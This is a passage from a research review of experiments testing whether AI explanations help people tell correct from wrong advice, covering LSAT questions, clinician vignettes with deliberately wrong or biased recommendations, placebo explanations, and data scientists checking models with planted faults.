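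The LSAT experiment is the closest early forerunner of studies on language-model reasoning. Its explanations were in ordinary prose, and the arguments for wrong answers sounded much like those for right ones. But people wrote the explanations separately from the model, whereas a language model writes its own reasoning trace. Participants saw only a finished argument for the AI's conclusion, with no intermediate steps from the AI to inspect.

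The experiment gave people a reasonable chance to think for themselves. The AI's answer and the arguments appeared in a separate panel to the right of the question so that people could try the question first, and many said they used the AI to check an answer they had already reached. They spent an average of 57 seconds on each law-school question, compared with 17 to 19 seconds on a review. Only about a third of candidates passed the two screening questions and finished the task. Even so, explaining the top answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

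Only 2% of participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's answer on the LSAT questions, compared with 17% on the reviews. The researchers suggest that checking an argument takes more effort than glancing at highlighted words. Other participants said they had weighed the AI's argument against their own reasoning, which is sensible if a good argument is a sign of a right answer. But every answer came with an argument, so the presence of one was no evidence that the answer was right, and participants had to judge whether the argument was sound.

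People who read arguments for the AI's top two answers were about as accurate overall as people who read an argument for only one (p = 0.68). Each question had four options, so the right answer might not be among those two, and participants still had to decide between the arguments. Researchers later tried two-sided explanations written by language models.

On the LSAT questions, 66% of people who saw top-two explanations and 63% of those who saw adaptive ones still said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Judged by these responses alone, the explanations would have seemed successful.

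Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. By their account, the LSAT arguments failed because they did not allow this, and neither did the highlights on the reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree that verification is essential. Information that reveals little about the answer can still help if it shows people when the model is unreliable, because they can then fall back on what they know. For example, people used the confidence score well, even though it cannot prove an answer right or wrong.

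### Agreeing too often, or on the wrong questions

The framework that Guo and colleagues published in 2024 suggests that making people more sceptical of the AI, the obvious remedy if explanations make them rely on it too much, would have achieved little on the LSAT. The LSAT was the only one of the three tasks they reanalysed.

As they did for the hotel reviews, they separate how often people side with the AI in a disagreement from how well they choose when to do so. The calculation uses four scores. R₀ is the score from always following whichever partner is better on average. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each partner is to be right and chooses between them on every question. Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and B is the participants' actual score. This gives two kinds of loss:

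reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a woman and the AI disagree on ten questions and each is right on five. Always siding with the AI, or never doing so, would give her five correct answers, while an ideal decision-maker would get all ten. She sides with the AI six times, so she could get at most nine right. She gets seven because she sometimes trusts the AI on the wrong questions. Her reliance loss is (10 − 9) / 5 = 0.2 and her discrimination loss is (9 − 7) / 5 = 0.4. Siding with the AI five times, as the ideal decision-maker does, would recover at most one of the three lost answers.

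In the LSAT data, people sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would in every condition, including the one without explanations. This excess agreement lowered their performance very little. Most of their performance loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The reanalysis also confirmed that people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, though they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

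Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance cancelled out the benefits of explanations, and they designed the adaptive version to reduce it. The reanalysis suggests instead that people mainly needed help telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. That would also explain why adaptive explanations lowered agreement when the AI was unsure without making people significantly more accurate. It also fits the finding that explaining the top answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, because an explanation can make people more willing to agree with everything without helping them tell which answers are right.

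The size of the possible improvement is uncertain, however. The main analysis treats the experiment's own data as a perfect guide to when each partner is right, so its ideal decision-maker has knowledge that no participant could have had. Guo and colleagues call the resulting estimate an upper bound. When they repeated the analysis with a more cautious method that groups similar cases together, discrimination was still the main source of loss. The framework also requires each person's answer without the AI, but participants saw the AI's answer from the start, so the reanalysis had to estimate their unaided answers from how people tend to answer each question.

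Guo, Ustun and Hullman examined whether the explanations in the review tasks could have helped people at all. An explanation is calculated from the review and the AI's prediction, so a perfect reader who already had both would learn nothing from it. It can help real people only by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise miss. Except for LIME's top-answer highlights on the book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's unaided judgments already reflected. The researchers say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

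Explanations might help more if they focused on what people overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested this with a modified form of SHAP. Ordinary SHAP shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. Their version shows how each input affects the value of the information the prediction adds to people's own judgments. In an online experiment, seeing both versions reduced people's errors, compared with working alone, by more than seeing only ordinary SHAP or no explanation.

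## Clinicians given wrong recommendations with reasons attached

Bansal and colleagues had avoided medical decisions partly on ethical grounds, but researchers can get around that problem with vignettes, which are short written cases. Clinicians choose a treatment or diagnosis for each case, and no patient is hurt if they follow bad advice. Two large vignette experiments tested explanations alongside wrong advice. The wrong advice clearly worsened clinicians' decisions in both, but neither experiment showed that the explanations made them worse still. Other researchers have nonetheless cited both as evidence against explanations.

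### Antidepressants for five invented patients

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians to choose antidepressants. Of these, 195 were psychiatrists, and the typical participant had been prescribing antidepressants for ten years. In practice, doctors often make this choice by trial and error, and a third of patients are still not in remission after trying as many as four treatments.

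The researchers wrote descriptions of five patients. Each patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a medical condition that ruled out some of the others. Five experts in psychiatric drugs then rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's score for each patient was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked.

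Every clinician saw 17 vignettes in random order. Five came without a recommendation, to measure unaided performance. The other 12 reused the same patients with new names and ages, and each came with a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as a model's output. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct. The researchers attributed each one to a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of any one model's reliability.

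The recommendation appeared at the top of a list of five drugs. When it was wrong, the other four drugs on the list were still reasonable. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which treatment guidelines advise against in such cases. The recommendations came in four versions:

- Some had no explanation.
- Some had a placebo explanation, which stated only that recommendations were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", the standard codes for diagnoses.
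- Feature-based explanations highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- Heuristic explanations gave rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Two experts had compiled the rules.

Clinicians working alone scored 0.357 on average, so the experts rated their typical choice as worse than fair. They scored 0.384 with a correct recommendation, not a significant improvement (p = 0.366), and 0.299 with a wrong one, significantly worse than working alone (p = 0.0018). They averaged 0.356 across all the vignettes with recommendations, almost the same as working alone.

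Someone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Clinicians therefore lost far more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. They also seem to have had little ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. They rated the helpfulness of correct recommendations at 3.52 on a five-point scale and wrong ones at 3.40, and they were about equally confident in their choices in both cases.

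### Whether the reasons did the harm

In the study's best-known result, clinicians scored 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, which highlighted facts about the patient. This was significantly lower than their score without any recommendation (p = 0.004). No other kind of explanation produced a significant drop. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice and could make overreliance worse.

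The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Comparing 0.262 with unaided work measures the combined effect of the wrong advice and the explanation. Isolating the explanation's effect requires comparing 0.262 with the result for the same wrong advice without an explanation, and that difference was not significant.

| Average score (95% interval) | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
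|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Feature-based | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Heuristic | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |

Clinicians scored 0.059 lower with unexplained wrong advice than when working alone, and another 0.036 lower when the wrong advice came with highlighted facts. Only the total drop of 0.095 was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the effect of the highlighted facts between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.03. The highlighted facts may well have done harm, but the experiment was too small to tell, because each clinician saw only four wrong recommendations, spread over the four versions.

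However, clinicians given wrong advice scored slightly higher with either of the other two kinds of explanation, a placebo or a rule of thumb, than with no explanation. The scores for wrong advice with the three kinds of explanation average 0.300, almost exactly the score for wrong advice with no explanation.

As with the LSAT questions, a lower score is only indirect evidence that clinicians agreed with a wrong recommendation, because a clinician could reject the wrong drug and then pick another poor one.

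Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the highlighted facts were persuasive because they were simple, and people tend to find simple explanations more probable. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden (2021) offered another account in a letter to the journal, *When is accuracy off-target?*, pointing out that clinicians choose a drug by weighing medical evidence against the facts about a particular patient. A model that lists such facts may seem to be doing the same, although this one supposedly predicted only whether the patient would keep taking the drug.

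Both accounts are plausible, but if either is right, highlighted facts should also make correct advice more persuasive. Clinicians given correct advice scored 0.397 with the highlighted facts and 0.394 with no explanation. So if showing the facts did harm, it did so without making advice more convincing in general.

McCradden reads the experiment as contradicting the idea that explanations can make black boxes safe. The data support a weaker claim, that none of these explanations measurably reduced the damage from wrong advice. The rules of thumb came closest, at 0.327, but the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it may be because clinicians could use a general rule about drugs to check the recommendation, as Fok and Weld think an explanation should allow.

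Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar" with it. The more familiar clinicians were more confident (r = 0.129) and rated the recommendations more helpful (r = 0.317), yet they chose worse drugs (r = −0.188).

McCradden takes this as a hopeful sign that clinicians who understand machine learning may appreciate the model's information while remembering that it covers only one of the things that matter to a patient. But most of the recommendations were correct, so a clinician who understood them well should have accepted far more than 5% of them. Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time.

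Careless answers would produce the same pattern. A participant who ticked high numbers on every scale and chose drugs without reading would appear familiar with machine learning, confident, pleased with the advice and inaccurate. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. Of the 220 participants, 45 claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning, which is a lot for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists in 2019. It is a conjecture that some participants answered carelessly, but if they did, their answers would also have obscured any real differences between the explanations.

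### Reasons with nothing in them

Jacobs and colleagues included the placebo to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. The idea comes from a psychology experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library copier in New York and asked to go first, giving either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or one that added nothing to the request ("because I have to make copies").

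The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script, agreeing to a request that comes with a reason without considering what the reason is. They had predicted that people would start to think once the favour inconvenienced them, and for a large favour the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

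The famous half of this result depends on five people. The researchers' significance test compared the no-reason group with both groups that heard a reason. Fisher's exact test comparing only the empty-reason and no-reason groups gives p = 0.08. A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), gave the theory less support. In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, agreement depended on which reason the experimenter gave, which should not happen if any reason will do. The original has remained popular nevertheless, and the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations, many of them unsceptical.

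Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to computers. They wanted to know whether an empty explanation would earn as much trust as a real one. If it did, companies could reassure users without telling them anything. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives.

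Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was. The three groups rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations on a five-point scale, with median answers of 3, 4 and 5 respectively. On the other questions about trust, the placebo explanations scored as well as the real ones.

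Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. This looks like a placebo effect on reliance, but one of the placebo sentences included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to a sentence that merely looked like a reason.

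Eiband and colleagues had only ten people in each group, so they did no significance tests and called for larger studies, including some on high-risk decisions such as medical ones. They also recommended that researchers compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues ran their experiment a few months later, with such a placebo and far more participants, and found no sign of a placebo effect. Clinicians who saw the placebo, a sentence about diagnostic codes, scored a little lower with correct advice and a little higher with wrong advice than clinicians who saw no explanation. The opposite would have happened if the placebo had made them agree with the advice more often. Langer and colleagues would probably have expected this result, because choosing a drug for a patient is more like the large favour at the photocopier than the small one.

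An explanation can also be detailed but have nothing to do with the model. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call such explanations bogus. They asked 80 people to judge whether ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest, from the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw predictions attributed to an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The researchers had invented the AI and generated its predictions so that exactly half were right and so that they contradicted about half of each participant's correct answers.

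Half the participants saw a paragraph of reasons with each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain. Some of the paragraphs included praise for the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo, although participants had learned that the AI had access only to the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this discrepancy, and most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

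When the AI contradicted them, participants switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average, both with and without explanations. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 with them. When switching was a mistake, the average rates were 9% without explanations and 7% with them. None of these differences is significant, but with so little switching in either group, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect.

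As in the third apartment experiment, participants had also committed to an answer first, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the group with bogus explanations had a median of −0.22 and the group without them had −0.55. Only 31 people filled it in. If the difference is real, the explanations led people to report more trust in the AI but not to follow it more often.

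Poor explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Unlike placebo explanations, they give people something to disagree with. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

### Chest X-rays with the model's mistake highlighted

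McCradden also questioned whether "accuracy" is the right measure for a choice of antidepressant. Patients differ in which side effects they can tolerate, and a doctor who prescribes a cheaper drug because the patient cannot afford the best one has not made an error. Diagnosis is simpler in this respect because the patient either has the disease or does not.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how AI explanations affected diagnoses made by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The experiment was relevant to policy because the US Food and Drug Administration had called for medical AI to show its logic so that clinicians could review it.

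Each clinician saw nine vignettes based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. The first two vignettes had no AI input, the next six came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and the last came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

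The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six AI vignettes and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with all six vignettes and 231 to see only the ratings.

The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model most. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat map for the age-biased model highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat, a co-author told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health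 care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had meant the biased models' heat maps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Rating only | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

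The biased models caused large losses, and the heat maps did not undo them. Clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.3 points less than clinicians who did not, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. This is a direct, randomized test of what the explanation added to wrong advice, unlike the antidepressant study's comparison of 0.262 with unaided work. There is no sign that heat maps made the loss worse. The interval rules out all but a small additional harm, and heat maps could have prevented more than half of the loss.

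The averages were slightly better with explanations whether the model was sound or biased, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review and LSAT experiments. Neither difference is large enough to rely on.

Later papers have not always made this distinction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that transparency can be counterproductive and cites the 9.1-point loss among clinicians who saw explanations. The passage omits the 11.3-point loss among those who did not, so a reader could easily think the explanations caused the 9.1-point loss.

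Even so, it is surprising that the heat maps did not help more, since LIME's explanations had helped graduate students spot the snow in the husky pictures. But those students were judging a classifier on pictures of animals they could recognise, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing patients in cases they got wrong about a quarter of the time without help. A heat map also shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. To recognise the bias, a clinician who saw highlighted bone had to work out that thin bones suggest old age, and that the model was using age as a shortcut to pneumonia. Jabbour said the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Researchers later tested written explanations against heat maps in radiology.

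Unexplained biased ratings did harm mainly by lowering specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The Hospitalist reports that explanations did little to improve specificity. The resulting errors were mostly diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Radiologists, who specialize in reading X-rays, might have benefited more from the heat maps.

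### Clinical experiments since then

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) summarized the clinical literature as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. The two large experiments fit the second claim better than the first, because explanations did not clearly change how closely clinicians followed the advice in either one.

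Few studies have tested what explanations do when the AI is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI.

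In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the wrong classification in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Clinicians also follow mistakes that come without explanations, so that figure alone cannot show what the explanations contributed. The other study is more informative because it varied how much explanation 28 clinicians received with advice on breast cancer. Their diagnoses became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed, while their trust did not change. This resembles the information overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected in the apartment experiments.

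Other studies in the review suggest that the AI's answer matters more than its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. When a hospital introduced an accurate model with heat maps in its emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to it. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies they reviewed as at high risk of bias, mostly because few clinicians took part.

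*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared eight clinicians' insulin doses for 40 patients with an expert panel's doses. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale. They saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

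In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with a scrambled one. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the fall may mean only that clinicians reasonably felt less sure when the explanation made no sense.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more favourable result. In an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct, clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none.

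Less experienced clinicians seem to benefit most from explained advice. In the insulin study, only the junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the AI's explained advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not improve significantly. Less experienced clinicians are also the most vulnerable to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

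## Data scientists checking faulty models with explanation tools

In several studies, data scientists using explanation tools missed many of the faults that researchers had planted. One might expect them to be harder to mislead than the clinicians, because they build models for a living and some use these tools to look for faults before anyone relies on a model. It is harder to tell whether the tools misled them or merely failed to help.

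### False ages in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met at work. They then built six such problems into a task that used 1994 US census records and models that predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. One problem can arise when data scientists replace missing values with an average, as they often do. To imitate it, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This made predicted income jump at 38, which appeared as a spike in the tools' charts.

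Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model for themselves. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so its charts show the model itself. The other five used a black-box model with SHAP scores for its inputs.

The researchers asked about each problem directly and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Ten questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the largest effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP because a publicly available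 tool "must be doing something right".

### Charts with the labels swapped

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with the same data, models and tools, and got 197 usable responses from people with experience of machine learning. Of these people, 97 saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the inputs that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most, and vice versa.

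People who saw the swapped names were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to what the chart showed. But they were no less confident in the explanations, and no less likely to think the model was ready for use. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two-thirds or so favoured deploying it.

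Most participants justified deploying the model by intuition, based on their experience with other models. One thought the performance figures looked good and would deploy the model to see if it worked. Some said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgment. Others used the charts to build a story. One participant approved of the higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, looking at swapped names, thought it made "actual sense" for a married, white, college-educated person in full-time work to have a high income.

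Participants had some reason to trust the performance figures, since both models were about 90% accurate on test data. But high test accuracy cannot reveal a fault that is also in the test data. Participants could have spotted the false ages in the charts if they had known how to read them. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% of participants could accurately say what its score axis measured, and about half misunderstood it completely.

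Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists misuse explanation tools and trust them too much. Participants' comments support this, but the survey cannot show that the tools made anyone more willing to deploy the model, because everyone saw explanations. Two-thirds might have approved the model based on the accuracy figure alone.

### A comparison with no tool

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison group, which had no explanation tool. In this preregistered experiment, 119 machine learning practitioners worked on the same census data, again with false ages. The comparison group had an ordinary model and hints about useful code. The others had GAM charts, SHAP charts or one of two interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which input they would remove from the model.

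| Group averages | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

All four groups with tools were significantly faster and less accurate. Their scores are even worse than they look because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%.

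The researchers attribute this to satisficing, the habit of settling for the first answer that seems good enough. A finished chart provides such an answer immediately. People without a chart had to find one themselves, and they more often read the documentation and wrote their own code. The interactive dashboards were meant to encourage more careful thought, but participants found them tiring and did no better.

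The questions may have made the tools look more harmful than they were. For each question, the researchers wrote a wrong option that matched what stood out most in the chart. On at least one question, people without a tool saw the chart only if they opened a hint, so they were less likely to see what made the wrong option appealing. They opened about three of the five hints on average, compared with about one and a half among people with GAM or SHAP charts. But people with the dashboards opened as many hints as the group without tools and still scored near 41%, so the hints alone cannot explain the gap in scores.

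People without tools also gave more cautious ratings when asked about using the data and model in practice. Kaur and colleagues did not report a significance test for this difference, but it is the closest either study comes to showing that explanation tools make practitioners more willing to approve a faulty model.

### Ignored or persuasive

People can fail to reject a faulty model because they ignore the explanation or because it persuades them. An explanation they ignore is useless but leaves their rating of the model unchanged, whereas one that persuades them does harm by making them rate the model higher than they would have without it.

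In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had no predictions-only group to isolate the effect of the explanations, but they did ask participants for their reasons. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

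Three of the four faulty models gave wrong labels. One was trained on randomly labelled pictures, one had a scrambled final layer, and one was tested on breeds missing from its training. Participants rejected all three, nearly always because of the labels. A heat map adds little once someone has seen a beagle labelled as a pug. The maps were close to useless for judging these models, but they did not lead anyone to accept one.

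The fourth faulty model had learned to identify dog breeds by the background, much like the husky classifier that relied on snow. In its training pictures, every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model could still label the breeds correctly. Unlike the husky test, this experiment also included a model without faults.

| Average rating by type of heat map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
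|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people relied primarily on the predictions, not the maps, holds for the three models with wrong labels but not for this one. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, and with two of the three types of map they rated the model at least 1.5 points below the sound one. They were less decisive than about the wrong labels, and some still recommended the model. With the third type, Integrated Gradients, they rated it no lower than the sound model.

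Some of the doubt may have come from the pictures, because a pug pasted onto a highway looks odd even without a heat map. People can also find hidden biases from predictions alone. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) showed 30 laypeople pictures of invented animals, sorted by a classifier's score. Without further explanation, 43% noticed that the classifier relied on colour and 47% that it relied on rotation.

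*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later reported a larger experiment, which included a group that saw only predictions. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal unrelated to the breed. The researchers warned one group about such signals but not the other.

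Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Others saw results from TCAV, a method that scores how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as floppy ears. A third kind of explanation showed the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction.

| Median rating (1 to 5) | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
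|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective because people without a warning never clearly rejected the faulty model. Those who saw explanations gave it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided tester may let the model through. But people who saw only predictions gave it a 4, so the explanations made people slightly more doubtful rather than persuading them. The influential training pictures deserve the least credit, because people who saw them also gave the sound model a 3.

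This seems to conflict with the census experiment, where practitioners without a tool gave more cautious ratings. The difference may be due to how easily people could recognise the fault. A heat map of a dog obviously should not highlight the background, but a chart of incomes mostly shows sensible patterns, and the spike at 38 is easy to explain away. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including how long people without explanations spent studying the model.

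Heat maps are also a weak tool for finding unknown faults. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays and pasted a hospital's tag onto the pictures of one age group. The heat maps could reveal that a model relied on the tag only if the inspector chose an X-ray that had one. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, which could make a sound model look faulty. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the maps hardly showed it at all. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanations and argues that some may detect unknown signals after all.

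### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Knowing about dogs made people good at catching wrong labels, because they could check each one against the picture. It helped less when the labels were right but the model had reached them in the wrong way. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that people might rely on the labels less in a field they know nothing about, since they could not tell which ones were wrong.

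In the census studies, knowledge of the subject sometimes made participants worse at checking the models. They used their own ideas about who earns a lot to explain odd results or to answer without looking closely. One participant in the 2024 experiment reported relying mostly on common sense about age, occupation and working hours.

Skill with the tools gave limited protection. In the 2020 survey, people who read the charts more accurately and people who had worked with machine learning for longer thought the model less ready for use. People with more experience also tended to be less confident that the model was reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call this relationship strong, but the correlation was only −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw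 no problems in charts with swapped names.

The 2024 experiment found even less benefit from experience. Experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. People who had spent more hours with such tools were somewhat less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out in the chart, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in those choices. More accurate participants tended to be less confident (r = −0.25). None of these analyses of experience was a preregistered test, and people who seek out more experience may differ in other ways.

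Knowing what kind of fault to look for may matter more than general experience, but only if the explanation can reveal that fault. In the 2022 dog-breed experiment, people who had the warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4, and people who had TCAV but no warning rated it 3. Only people who had both rated it 2, and Adebayo and colleagues counted only this group as rejecting the model.

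## Correct advice paired with a wrong explanation

In many of the experiments so far, the explanation got worse whenever the advice did. Bansal and colleagues' law-school participants, for example, read sound arguments for the AI's right answers and unsound ones for its wrong answers. To find out how much the quality of the explanation matters, researchers have to vary the advice and the explanation separately, which gives four combinations. In this example, the AI names the bird in a photo and explains its answer with pictures of similar birds:

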